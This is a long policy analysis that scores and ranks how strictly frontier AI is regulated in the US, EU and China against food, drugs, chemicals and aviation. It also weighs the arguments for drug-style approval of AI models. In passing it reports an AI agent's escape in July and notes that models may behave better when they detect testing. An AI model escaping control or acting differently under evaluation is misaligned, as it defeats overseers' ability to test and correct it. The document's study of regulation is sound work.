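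*Boiling the Frog* points out that many AI agents are also generative AI services, so a company that offered one to the public would need the usual security assessment and filing. But testing an agent's written answers shows little about what it does when it can send emails, make payments or run programs. To fill this gap, China's standards body has announced a mandatory standard called *General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application*, which would be binding once final.

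China moved faster on AI companions. Its interim rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The December 2025 draft proposed that a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide, and that the service remind users to take a break after two hours. It also stressed the duty to register. The CAC listed one such service among the filings it accepted in September and October 2026. The AI girlfriends in Max Tegmark's sandwich-shop story would therefore face a government check in China before anyone could legally offer them to the public.

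China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, has had one in its legislative plans since 2023, and the government's main economic planning agency called for faster work on it in July 2026. For now, most of the rules are ministry measures, which are quicker to write and change than a statute.

### Penalties and enforcement

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own and refer officials to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where none of those laws sets a penalty, officials can warn a company, order it to correct the problem or suspend its service. The highest fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), not much more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The personal data law allows much larger fines, up to 5 percent of a company's turnover in the previous year.

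A large developer probably worries more about losing access to the market. According to Pi and colleagues, a developer that doesn't file may face a blocked launch, forced removal, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. The CAC can also have foreign services cut off if they break Chinese rules. Shenzhen, meanwhile, has offered companies a reward of up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register.

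Chinese regulators act against far more AI products than the filing lists contain. According to Merits & Tree's newsletter, they dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal content in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI. The official term for "dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to a ban. Only 2,200 services and applications had been filed or registered by the end of October, so most of the 14,000 products can't have been on the lists. Many AI products evidently reach the Chinese public without filing or registration, although regulators pursue them afterwards. Neither the American states nor the EU has acted against AI products on a similar scale.

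### Export controls

Chinese developers may soon need permission to transfer some of their technology abroad. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology.

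The prohibited AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on China's key sensitive data and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. The ban also covers some methods of designing advanced AI chips. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

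The ministries took comments until 15 November, but from the first day companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and they must do so until the final list takes effect (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, said that this covers even exports already under way, and that in most cases a control is not a ban (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)). Registration requires companies only to notify the government, but they would need its approval to get the licences in the draft.

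The Chinese draft is narrower in one respect than the American order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. It would control the transfer of restricted models, including running them on computers overseas, but not foreigners' access through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A customer in Brazil, for example, could still use a chatbot that runs in China.

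Downloadable models are harder to fit into such a system, because publishing the weights exports them to every country at once. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, but a developer might still need a licence before publishing the weights of a new model that contains restricted technology. The government would then decide whether the model could be released, even though its filing rules may not cover it, but would base that decision on the technology's value to China rather than the danger to the public.

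## Where does frontier AI rank?

By written law, frontier AI in the United States ranks well below packaged food, which ranks below drugs, chemicals and aviation. The EU and China regulate AI more strictly, and in China it ranks about level with food. This ranking scores each industry from 0 to 4 on the six dimensions of stringency: the detail of the rules, permission before sale, licences, inspection, penalties and liability.

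No published index covers AI and the four older industries together, so these scores are new judgements, and someone else who read the same rules might score differently. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warned that a badly built composite index can mislead. They recommended making every judgement visible, testing whether the results are robust, and showing the separate scores alongside the total. The ranking of federal agencies by Anderson-Samways and colleagues shows why the separate scores matter. The National Science Foundation, which funds research and isn't a regulator, ranked above about 99 percent of agencies, mainly because 37 percent of its staff have doctorates.

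### The scale

Each score describes the rules a company faces for a typical new product: a packaged food, a prescription drug, an airliner, an industrial chemical or a frontier model. The scores cover rules that apply by the end of 2026, so they include the EU's new liability rules, which start on 9 December, but not the New York and Illinois laws, which start on 1 January 2027.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
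|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the rules | No safety rules for the product | Maker must have a safety plan but sets its own limits | Rules also say how to assess the main risks | Rules set limits or pass marks for some risks | Detailed technical standards for most of the product or how it is made |
| Permission before sale | None | Publication or notice | Notice, with a period for objection | Approval on the maker's evidence | Approval, plus permission to run the tests |
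| Licences | None | Registration | Permit or registration, with official checks of some sites first | Officials must check the firm or site first | As 3, and key workers need licences |
| Inspection after sale | No power to inspect or test | Power or agreement to do so, but no regular programme | Regular checks, but most makers wait over three years | Most makers face a check at least every three years | Inspectors permanently assigned to the main sites |
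| Penalties | None | Fines too small to matter to the firms covered | Heavy fines or a power to stop sales, not yet used | Heavy fines or stopped sales, in actual use | As 3, and officials have ordered a product out of use nationwide within days |
| Liability | Law bars most claims | Special law caps or restricts claims | Victims generally have to prove fault | Maker pays for harm from a defect, even if it was careful | Maker can be liable without a defect, or must insure against harm to the public |

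A product gets the top score for permission if the government controls its testing as well as its sale, as with new aircraft.

### Scores for the older industries

The next table scores the American rules. It includes a New York City sandwich shop, to test Max Tegmark's claim.

| Dimension | Packaged food | Sandwich shop | Drugs | Chemicals | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 3: limits on additives, but makers write their own safety plans | 3: set temperatures for storing and cooking food | 4: detailed manufacturing standards | 4: detailed limits on emissions and workplace exposure | 4: numerical standards for structure and evacuation |
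| Permission | 0: most new foods need no notice | 0: nobody approves the recipes | 4: FDA approval, and FDA can block trials | 3: EPA finding, but research needs no notice | 4: FAA approves the design and the test flights |
| Licences | 1: factories register | 2: permit, but the shop can open before a visit | 2: factories register, and FDA often visits before approving a drug | 2: many plants need pollution permits | 4: certificates for factories, pilots and mechanics |
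| Inspection | 2: 13.5% of facilities in 2023 | 3: 69.7% of restaurants in a year | 2: about 1 factory in 6 in 2023 | 3: every two years for the largest air polluters | 4: permanent teams at the largest firms |
| Penalties | 3: Family Dollar paid $41.7 million | 3: city can close the shop | 3: Fresenius Kabi Oncology paid $50 million | 3: TPC Group agreed to pay over $30 million | 4: FAA grounded the MD-11 within four days |
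| Liability | 3: strict for contaminated food | 3: the same | 3: strict for defects, with limited protection for new drugs | 4: cleanup costs even without carelessness | 3: no general protection for airliner makers |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.83 |

The sandwich shop scores higher than the food factory because it needs a permit and gets more frequent inspections. Regulation also varies a lot within the food industry. A slaughterhouse would score 3 for licences and 4 for inspection, raising its average to 2.67.

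### Scores for frontier AI

The United States has two columns, one for written law and one for what the federal government did in 2026.

| Dimension | US, written law | US, government practice | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1: developers set their own danger thresholds | 1: federal test exists but is classified | 2: Code sets out how to assess four risks | 3: pass marks across 31 risks |
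| Permission | 1: report on the day of release | 2: up to 30 days' early access, and one release delayed | 1: notice with no waiting period | 3: filing number after official tests |
| Licences | 0: none | 0: none | 0: none | 1: filing identifies the firm and the person responsible |
| Inspection | 0: no right to enter a laboratory or test a model | 1: government tests models by agreement | 1: Commission can test models and has begun asking questions | 2: campaigns against thousands of products, with no fixed schedule |
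| Penalties | 1: at most $1 million per violation | 3: export order took two models off the market | 2: up to 3% of turnover, but no fines yet | 3: officials block and remove services |
| Liability | 2: victims usually have to prove fault | 2: the same | 3: software counts as a product from 9 December | 2: court required proof of fault |
| Average | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.33 |

American practice scores 2 for permission, mainly because of how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. OpenAI began with a limited preview on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given it "the green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, treats this as government approval. That would justify a 3, except that a developer that released a model without asking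 would break no licensing rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the system could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The practice column also applies only to closed models. The administration's framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore faces rules closer to those in the written-law column.

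Penalties get a 3 because of the export-control order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order doesn't merit a 4 because it formally barred only foreigners. It also wasn't a punishment for breaking a published safety rule. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile. A score based on this one episode could soon be out of date.

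### What holds under any weights

An average depends on how much each dimension counts, but some comparisons come out the same way whatever the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, set out criteria for telling these comparisons from those that other weights could reverse. The simplest case is dominance. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the scores of two industries on dimension *i*, and let *wᵢ* be its weight, which can't be negative. If *aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* on every dimension, then

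Σᵢ *wᵢaᵢ* ≥ Σᵢ *wᵢbᵢ*

for any set of weights. The first industry can never fall behind the second.

Drugs, chemicals and aviation each score at least as high as packaged food and all four AI columns on every dimension. So changing the weights cannot put frontier AI above any of these three industries, even when AI is scored on China's rules or the American government's practice.

Among the AI regimes, China scores at least as high as the United States on every dimension, in both law and practice. The EU does too, but only when compared with American law as written. CSIS similarly found, without using scores, that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

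Dominance has another advantage over averages because it depends only on the order of the steps, not their size. An average treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although going from no permission requirement to a simple notice is surely a smaller change for a company than going from a notice to approval.

### What depends on the weights

The table shows what happens to the averages when one dimension counts twice as much as each of the others.

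| Industry | Equal weights | Permission doubled | Inspection doubled | Liability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | 3.83 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Chemicals (US) | 3.17 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
| Drugs (US) | 3.00 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Sandwich shop (New York City) | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| AI (China) | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Packaged food (US) | 2.00 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
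| AI (EU) | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| AI (US practice) | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| AI (US law) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Drugs and chemicals have similar scores. Drugs score a point higher on permission, while chemicals score a point higher on both inspection and liability. Drugs therefore rank higher only if permission counts for more than inspection and liability combined. That weighting could be reasonable for someone who thinks of strictness mainly as years of trials before the first sale.

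The EU's AI rules and American practice have the same average score, but the EU scores higher on detailed rules and liability, and the United States on permission and penalties. Neither regime is stricter overall in any useful sense, because the order depends on how the criteria are weighted. If permission counts double, American practice leads by 1.57 to 1.43, and if liability counts double, the EU leads by 1.71 to 1.57.

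Written American law on AI scores higher than the rules for packaged food only on permission, where it leads by one point. Food leads by a total of eight points on the other five dimensions. If those five have equal weight, permission would need more than eight times the weight of each for AI to rank higher.

Government practice is much closer to food. It scores two points higher than food on permission and five points lower in total on the other dimensions, so it ranks higher if permission counts more than two and a half times as much as each other dimension. That is a strong preference, but some people hold it. Someone who cared only about permission would rank both packaged food and the sandwich shop at the bottom, below every AI regime.

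### AI compared with other industries in the same place

It is fairer to compare a government's AI rules with its own rules for older industries than with another country's. American food rules, for example, are a poor baseline for judging how China treats AI. Permission before sale is the easiest requirement to compare.

| Product | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary packaged food | 0: none | 0: none | 0: none |
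| Industrial chemicals | 3: EPA finding | 2: registration, then usually a three-week wait | 3: certificate for large quantities |
| Drugs | 4: control of trials and sale | 4: the same | 4: the same |
| Airliners | 4: control of test flights and design | 4: the same | 4: the same |
| Frontier AI | 1 by law, 2 in practice | 1: notice only | 3: filing number |

On this dimension, the United States, the EU and China all regulate AI more strictly than ordinary food and less strictly than drugs and airliners. In the United States and the EU, industrial chemicals face stricter requirements than AI models, although American practice has narrowed the gap. In China, the requirements for a new chatbot are as strict as those for a chemical.

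The other dimensions are harder to score outside the United States. National authorities in the EU carry out most inspections and set many of the penalties, and comparable Chinese figures are lacking. But the EU's rules are clear enough to compare AI with food on four dimensions, namely detail, permission, licences and liability. European food companies follow set limits on additives (3 points), need no approval for most products (0), must register (1) and are strictly liable for defects (3). That makes 7 points out of 16, compared with 6 for the EU's AI rules (2 + 1 + 0 + 3). Food inspectors also visit factories routinely, whereas the European Commission has only just begun to use its powers over AI. The EU therefore probably regulates AI a little less strictly than food, but the gap is much smaller than in the United States.

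In China, food companies and AI developers have the same total score on these four dimensions. Food companies get 9 points (3 + 0 + 3 + 3) because manufacturers need a licence and are strictly liable. AI developers also get 9 (3 + 3 + 1 + 2) because officials check the service but don't license the firm, and users who sue have to prove fault.

### Do restriction counts give the same order?

Restriction counts give broadly the same ranking as the American scores. Food ranks below chemicals and aviation on both measures, and AI ranks last if data processing and hosting, the closest category in RegData's averages, is used as a proxy.

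The two rankings differ at the top: chemicals come first by count, and aviation comes first by score. Air pollution rules probably explain much of this difference. In the data that Anderson-Samways and colleagues used, the federal regulation with the most restrictions sets emission standards for hazardous air pollutants. It has nearly seven times as many restrictions as the design standards for airliners. Long emission rules do burden chemical companies, but they don't require engineers to be licensed or inspectors to be permanently stationed in factories.

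Counts of restrictions can't confirm where drugs rank, because RegData's averages group drug makers with the rest of the chemical industry, and a count by agency mixes drugs with food, which the FDA also regulates. The FDA's total of about 946,000 restrictions, apparently added up over many years, is almost the same as the FAA's 923,000. When Anderson-Samways and colleagues asked five experts to name especially intensive or thorough regulators, two mentioned the FDA, and one each mentioned the EPA and the FAA. Their answers support a high rank for all three agencies but don't put them in order.

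The counts and scores agree, but they are not fully independent, because the score for detail partly measures the length of the rules. Without the detail score, the order does not change, with averages of 3.8 for aviation, 3.0 for chemicals, 2.8 for drugs, 1.8 for food and 0.8 for AI under American law.

### Is AI less regulated than a sandwich shop?

Tegmark's claim is usually about the United States, as in the worldspiritsockpuppet blog post *Why is AI so unregulated*. For each place, the table shows whether AI or a local sandwich shop faces stricter rules on each dimension.

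| Dimension | US, written law | US, government practice | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the rules | Shop | Shop | Shop | Level |
| Permission for the product | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Licences | Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Inspection | Shop | Shop | Shop | Unclear |
| Penalties | Shop | Level | Unclear | Unclear |
| Liability | Shop | Shop | Level | Shop |

Under written American law, the claim is right on five of the six dimensions. The exception arises because the shop's permit is scored as a licence for the premises, since no official approves the sandwiches. If the permit were scored as permission to sell, the shop would get 2 for permission and 0 for licences. It would then score at least as high as AI on every dimension, in both law and practice, so the claim would hold however the dimensions were weighted.

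Tegmark's point, however, is that the inspector can stop the sandwiches but not the AI. This is true under California's frontier AI law, which gives no official the power to block a release. It stopped being true of the federal government on 12 June 2026, and of the EU in August, when the European Commission gained that power. It is plainly false in China.

Lionel Levine's comparison of AI with taco carts in the Times Union is still mostly accurate. No AI developer in the United States needs the licence, course or inspection he described, but California now requires large developers to have the safety plan he said was missing.

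Daniel Solove's complaint about accountability is right for the United States and China, where people harmed by a chatbot usually have to prove fault. From 9 December, his complaint will be largely out of date in EU countries that have adopted the new liability rules.

### Which scores could a fair critic change?

Several of the scores are close calls:

- **Aviation, permission (4):** *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes aviation as rejecting self-certification by manufacturers, but Boeing's own employees carry out many of the FAA's checks. A critic could give 3.
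- **Chemicals, detail (4):** the detailed standards mostly cover factories rather than the new chemical itself, which could justify a 3.
- **Packaged food, permission (0):** infant formula needs notice and some additives need approval, so a critic could give 1.
- **AI in the US, liability (2):** a federal court in Florida has applied strict liability to parts of a chatbot app. If higher courts agreed, the score would be 3.
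- **AI in the EU, liability (3):** some national parliaments are late in adopting the new rules, so 2 would be fair for their countries.
- **AI in China, permission (3):** the official tests have no explicit legal basis, so someone who scored only written law might give 2.

Aviation would still rank first with an average of 3.67. Chemicals would drop to a tie with drugs, so the order of those two is uncertain. The EU's AI rules and American practice are so close that a lower score for liability would put the EU's rules behind.

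Packaged food scores seven points more in total than written American law on AI, so reversing their order would take eight one-point changes in AI's favour. Food leads American practice on AI by only three points. If practice's score for permission rose to 3, as Conner's argument implies, and its score for penalties rose to 4, its average would be 1.83, still just below food's 2.00. Two more one-point changes in AI's favour would reverse the order.

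The six dimensions also leave out incident reporting, where AI law is relatively strong. OpenAI reported the July escape of its agent to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But even if reporting were added as a seventh dimension, with AI under American law getting 4 and food an unfairly low 0, food would still score higher overall, by 1.71 to 1.29.

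China's rank is the least certain, because its tests mainly check for sensitive content. If only rules aimed at weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control counted, China's scores for detail and permission could both fall from 3 to 0. Its average would then be 1.33, below the EU's 1.50.

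## Does the ranking show that frontier AI is regulated too little or too much?

The ranking measures what the law requires, not what the public gains or loses from it, so AI's rank below packaged food doesn't prove that governments regulate AI too lightly. The right level of regulation depends on how likely a harm is, how large it would be, whether the rules would prevent it, and what people give up while they wait for the product.

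Suppose that a disaster would do damage *L* and has probability *p*, and that a rule would prevent a share *e* of such disasters. If the rule costs *C* in compliance and *D* in delayed benefits, it is worth having when

*e* × *p* × *L* > *C* + *D*

For example, an approval requirement might cost a developer $100 million per model and the public $5 billion in delayed benefits. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the chance of it is 1 in 100, and the tests would catch one dangerous model in five. The rule would then prevent $2 billion of damage on average, less than the $5.1 billion it costs. If the chance were 1 in 20, the rule would prevent $10 billion on average and be worth it. It would also be worth it at 1 in 100 if the tests caught three dangerous models in five.

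The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long estimated that contaminated food kills about 3,000 Americans a year. Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier AI, and much of the argument over regulation is about what to use instead.

### The case for stricter rules

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). Max Tegmark wants something similar. People who want stricter regulation mostly rely on three arguments.

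The first is that the worst harms could be severe and irreversible. Mark and Scher point out that governments usually adapt to a new technology after a catastrophe, and argue that this may be too late for an AI system more capable than people. Sceptics reply that the danger is speculative. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing laws to AI in each industry. But low odds alone don't rule out stricter regulation if the damage would be large enough.

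Another argument is that developers judge their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally. Lorica doubts the case for regulation but agrees that self-assessment isn't enough. He warns against copying credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks that issued the securities they rated, and which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

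The third argument is that penalties are too weak, which is hard to dispute when a company with billions in revenue faces a $1 million fine. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for independent audits and serious civil and criminal penalties. Opponents can answer that developers already risk losing much larger sums in lawsuits, although no company could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

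Congress may choose a milder rule than requiring approval before release. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a bipartisan draft bill in the House would rely on private audits after training and give no federal agency the power to block a release.

### The case against tighter control

Delay is the most obvious drawback of an approval system. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a medicine, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* adds that officials might refuse a useful medical model because they feared a few bad answers. Supporters of approval reply that only the most capable models would need it, and that people could keep using older ones in the meantime. Delay would still do some harm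 under those conditions, though less.

Officials could also misuse the power to approve. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects an AI regulator to punish companies that the government dislikes. He argues that the risk is greater than with most products because people use AI to express opinions.

Yet Londoño thinks the current informal system may be even worse than an "FDA for AI". When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on verbal evidence, and the company had to negotiate privately to get the restriction lifted. A system created by Congress would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also objects that the White House is acting without explicit authority from Congress. The administration's outgoing AI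 adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Another objection is that approval protects large companies from competition. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. It also argues that an official certificate would create a false sense of security, since developers can't fully predict their own models' mistakes.

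In *Certified Safe*, a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, Salvador (2024) replies that a computation threshold would exempt small firms. That works only while frontier training remains expensive. He estimated that the cost of matching a model at the 10^26 threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. A regulator would then have to cover many small firms or exempt capable models.

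Lorica prefers existing law, which has the advantage that courts and agencies already know how to apply it. A hospital regulator, for example, can judge a medical chatbot better than a general AI agency could. But no existing industry regulator is responsible for a model that escapes during a test.

### AI compared with other industries at the same age

Another useful comparison is between AI and the four older industries when they were young. The table counts the years from an early commercial milestone. The choice of milestone is debatable, and a different one would change the gaps.

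| Industry | Milestone | First broad safety law | Official approval before sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (US) | First scheduled airline, 1914 | 1926 (12 years) | 1926 (12 years) |
| Drugs (US) | Aspirin, 1899 | 1906 (7 years) | 1962 (63 years), after a weaker review from 1938 |
| Food (US) | Chicago's Union Stock Yards, 1865 | 1906 (41 years) | 1958, for additives (93 years) |
| Industrial chemicals (US) | Bakelite, an early plastic, 1907 | 1976 (69 years) | 2016 (109 years) |
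| AI (China) | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2023 (1 year) | 2023, in practice (1 year) |
| AI (EU) | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2025 (3 years) | None |
| AI (US) | ChatGPT, 2022 | No federal law; California's took effect in 2026 (4 years) | None in law |

Aviation is the best example of early regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and airworthiness certificates for commercial aircraft. Aviation companies had asked for federal rules because they believed people wouldn't fly until flying was safer.

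Mark and Scher trace the creation of the FAA to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people. But aircraft had needed federal certificates for three decades by then. The collision mainly exposed weak air traffic control, which Congress put under one agency in 1958.

Drug law followed disasters more closely. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed one within a year of the deaths.

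A disaster can create support for a law without determining what the law requires. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Salvador cites a count of 17 in the United States, where doctors had handed out samples. The scandal helped pass the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that new drugs worked, although thalidomide's main problem was safety.

AI regulation has come early when measured in years since the technology appeared, even in the United States, but it looks late when measured by the number of people already exposed. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926, while ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its launch. AI is also unusual because China, the EU and California all passed laws before any AI disaster had killed many people.

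Rules don't always become stricter as an industry ages, either. A US executive order from October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### What approval has achieved and cost

Some of the clearest evidence that drug approval helps comes from a review of medicines that had gone on sale under the 1938 law, which required evidence of safety but not of effectiveness. After the 1962 amendments, expert panels checked whether these drugs worked. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31 percent) ineffective, so doctors and patients had evidently not driven them off the market by themselves.

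In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs before and after the 1962 amendments and found that it had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He concluded that the lost innovation outweighed the benefit of keeping bad drugs off the market. But a comparison over time can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes, such as a shortage of promising new compounds.

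Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas dealt with this problem in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The comparison suggests that much of the American decline would have happened anyway, but that American regulation made it considerably worse.

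Faster approval can save lives. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers and shorten its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated an extreme upper limit on the harm of about 56,000 years of life lost, based on the drugs from this period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

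But rushing a review can be dangerous. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons, though FDA staff disputed the data.

Approval doesn't reveal every danger. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. After a median of almost 12 years, 32 percent had been withdrawn for safety reasons or had prompted a serious new warning. Companies are supposed to keep studying many drugs after approval. For drugs approved in 2008, they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later, according to a study cited in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024).

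The effect of aircraft certification is harder to isolate. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, but better engines, navigation and training must explain much of that improvement.

Home-built aircraft offer a rough comparison because they don't need the type certificate that factory-built ones do. The National Transportation Safety Board found that home-built aircraft made up about 10 percent of American private and other non-airline aircraft in 2011 but had 21 percent of the fatal accidents. Some of the difference may come from the pilots and how they fly rather than from certification.

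Certification can also fail, as it did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. It can even keep safety equipment out of use. In 2014 the FAA simplified its approval of an instrument that helps pilots of small aircraft avoid a stall, because the usual process had made the instrument too expensive for many owners.

The drug studies suggest that requiring approval for AI models could do more good than harm if the tests worked and the delays were short. A ten-month review, like the FDA's, would be a much bigger problem for AI than for medicines, because a drug can stay useful for decades, while a leading AI model might be out of date before the regulator had finished.

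### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined this question in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and developed the analysis with Ezell in their conference paper. They ask whether the conditions that make approval workable for drugs also exist in AI, and take no position on whether approval has been good for medicine.

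Unlike a drug, an AI model can change after approval, because its developer or customers can retrain it or remove its safeguards. If every change needs approval, the regulator will have too many cases to examine properly, but if only completely new models need it, a dangerous modification can avoid review. Results from one version may also be a poor guide to the next, whereas researchers can combine data from thousands of patients who took the same drug.

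Harm is also easier to measure in drug trials. If *n* patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true risk is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. For a trial of 3,000 people, this gives

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. The calculation assumes that the patients in the trial resemble those who will later take the drug.

Testers could ask an AI model millions of questions, but the same calculation would be misleading. A criminal looking for help with a weapon doesn't ask random questions, but keeps trying until one works. The model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

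Carpenter and Ezell add that nobody has a complete list of the harms to look for. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, but the worst disasters AI might cause have never happened. American regulators ran stress tests before 2008 but didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter therefore suggests that experts write detailed scenarios of what could go wrong, much as armed forces use war games. He warns that a frightening scenario doesn't by itself justify the strictest rule.

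Regulators also need to know that a product exists. Companies can't easily hide a new drug, since trials involve hospitals and patients, and insurers usually pay only for recognised treatments. A developer could secretly use a new AI model inside the company, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect it through data centres. Detection would be harder if training needed less computing power.

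The greatest difference between AI models and drugs may be that people can copy a model. A thief could steal a model that failed its tests, or an employee could leak it, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually isn't sold. Approval just before release would therefore come too late for some of the worst risks. It would also do little about models from other countries, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines.

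### Certification in stages

Salvador's answer is to start earlier. His proposal follows the FAA's certification of new aircraft, with four stages:

1. Before training a large model, the developer describes its plans and expected capabilities. The regulator checks its security and decides whether training may begin.
2. During training, the developer estimates the model's capabilities at intervals. The developer and the regulator agree on a list of safety requirements and how to test each one.
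3. After training, the developer runs the tests. The regulator checks the results and can repeat some of the tests itself.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may use it. Inspections and further tests continue after release.

This deals with several of Carpenter's objections. Security checks before training reduce the risk of theft, and approval for a particular use makes it clearer what the regulator has approved. Salvador also argues that a regulator may not need exact probabilities if it can require developers to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable.

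He lists 12 practical challenges and judges that five need substantial further work. Two of those five are choosing a complete set of safety requirements and showing that a model meets them, which are the main purposes of a certificate. Another is preventing a company from secretly using an unapproved model. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and an AI developer might similarly show the regulator a weaker or safer model than the one it uses.

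Better auditing could help, but Brundage and colleagues say that the two most demanding of their four levels of audit aren't yet feasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Mark and Scher conclude that a US agency would also need new authority from Congress, and that normal rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learning from them. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. It began with a 1906 law that let officials act against products already on sale, and moved to full approval in 1962. Lorica would support some lighter measures, including security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. None of these measures requires a regulator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

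Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the weakness of a gradual approach. Congress could correct the drug laws after the 1937 sulfanilamide disaster because the disaster ended once inspectors had collected the remaining bottles. If the first major AI disaster were much larger or impossible to stop, governments might not get the chance to learn from it.
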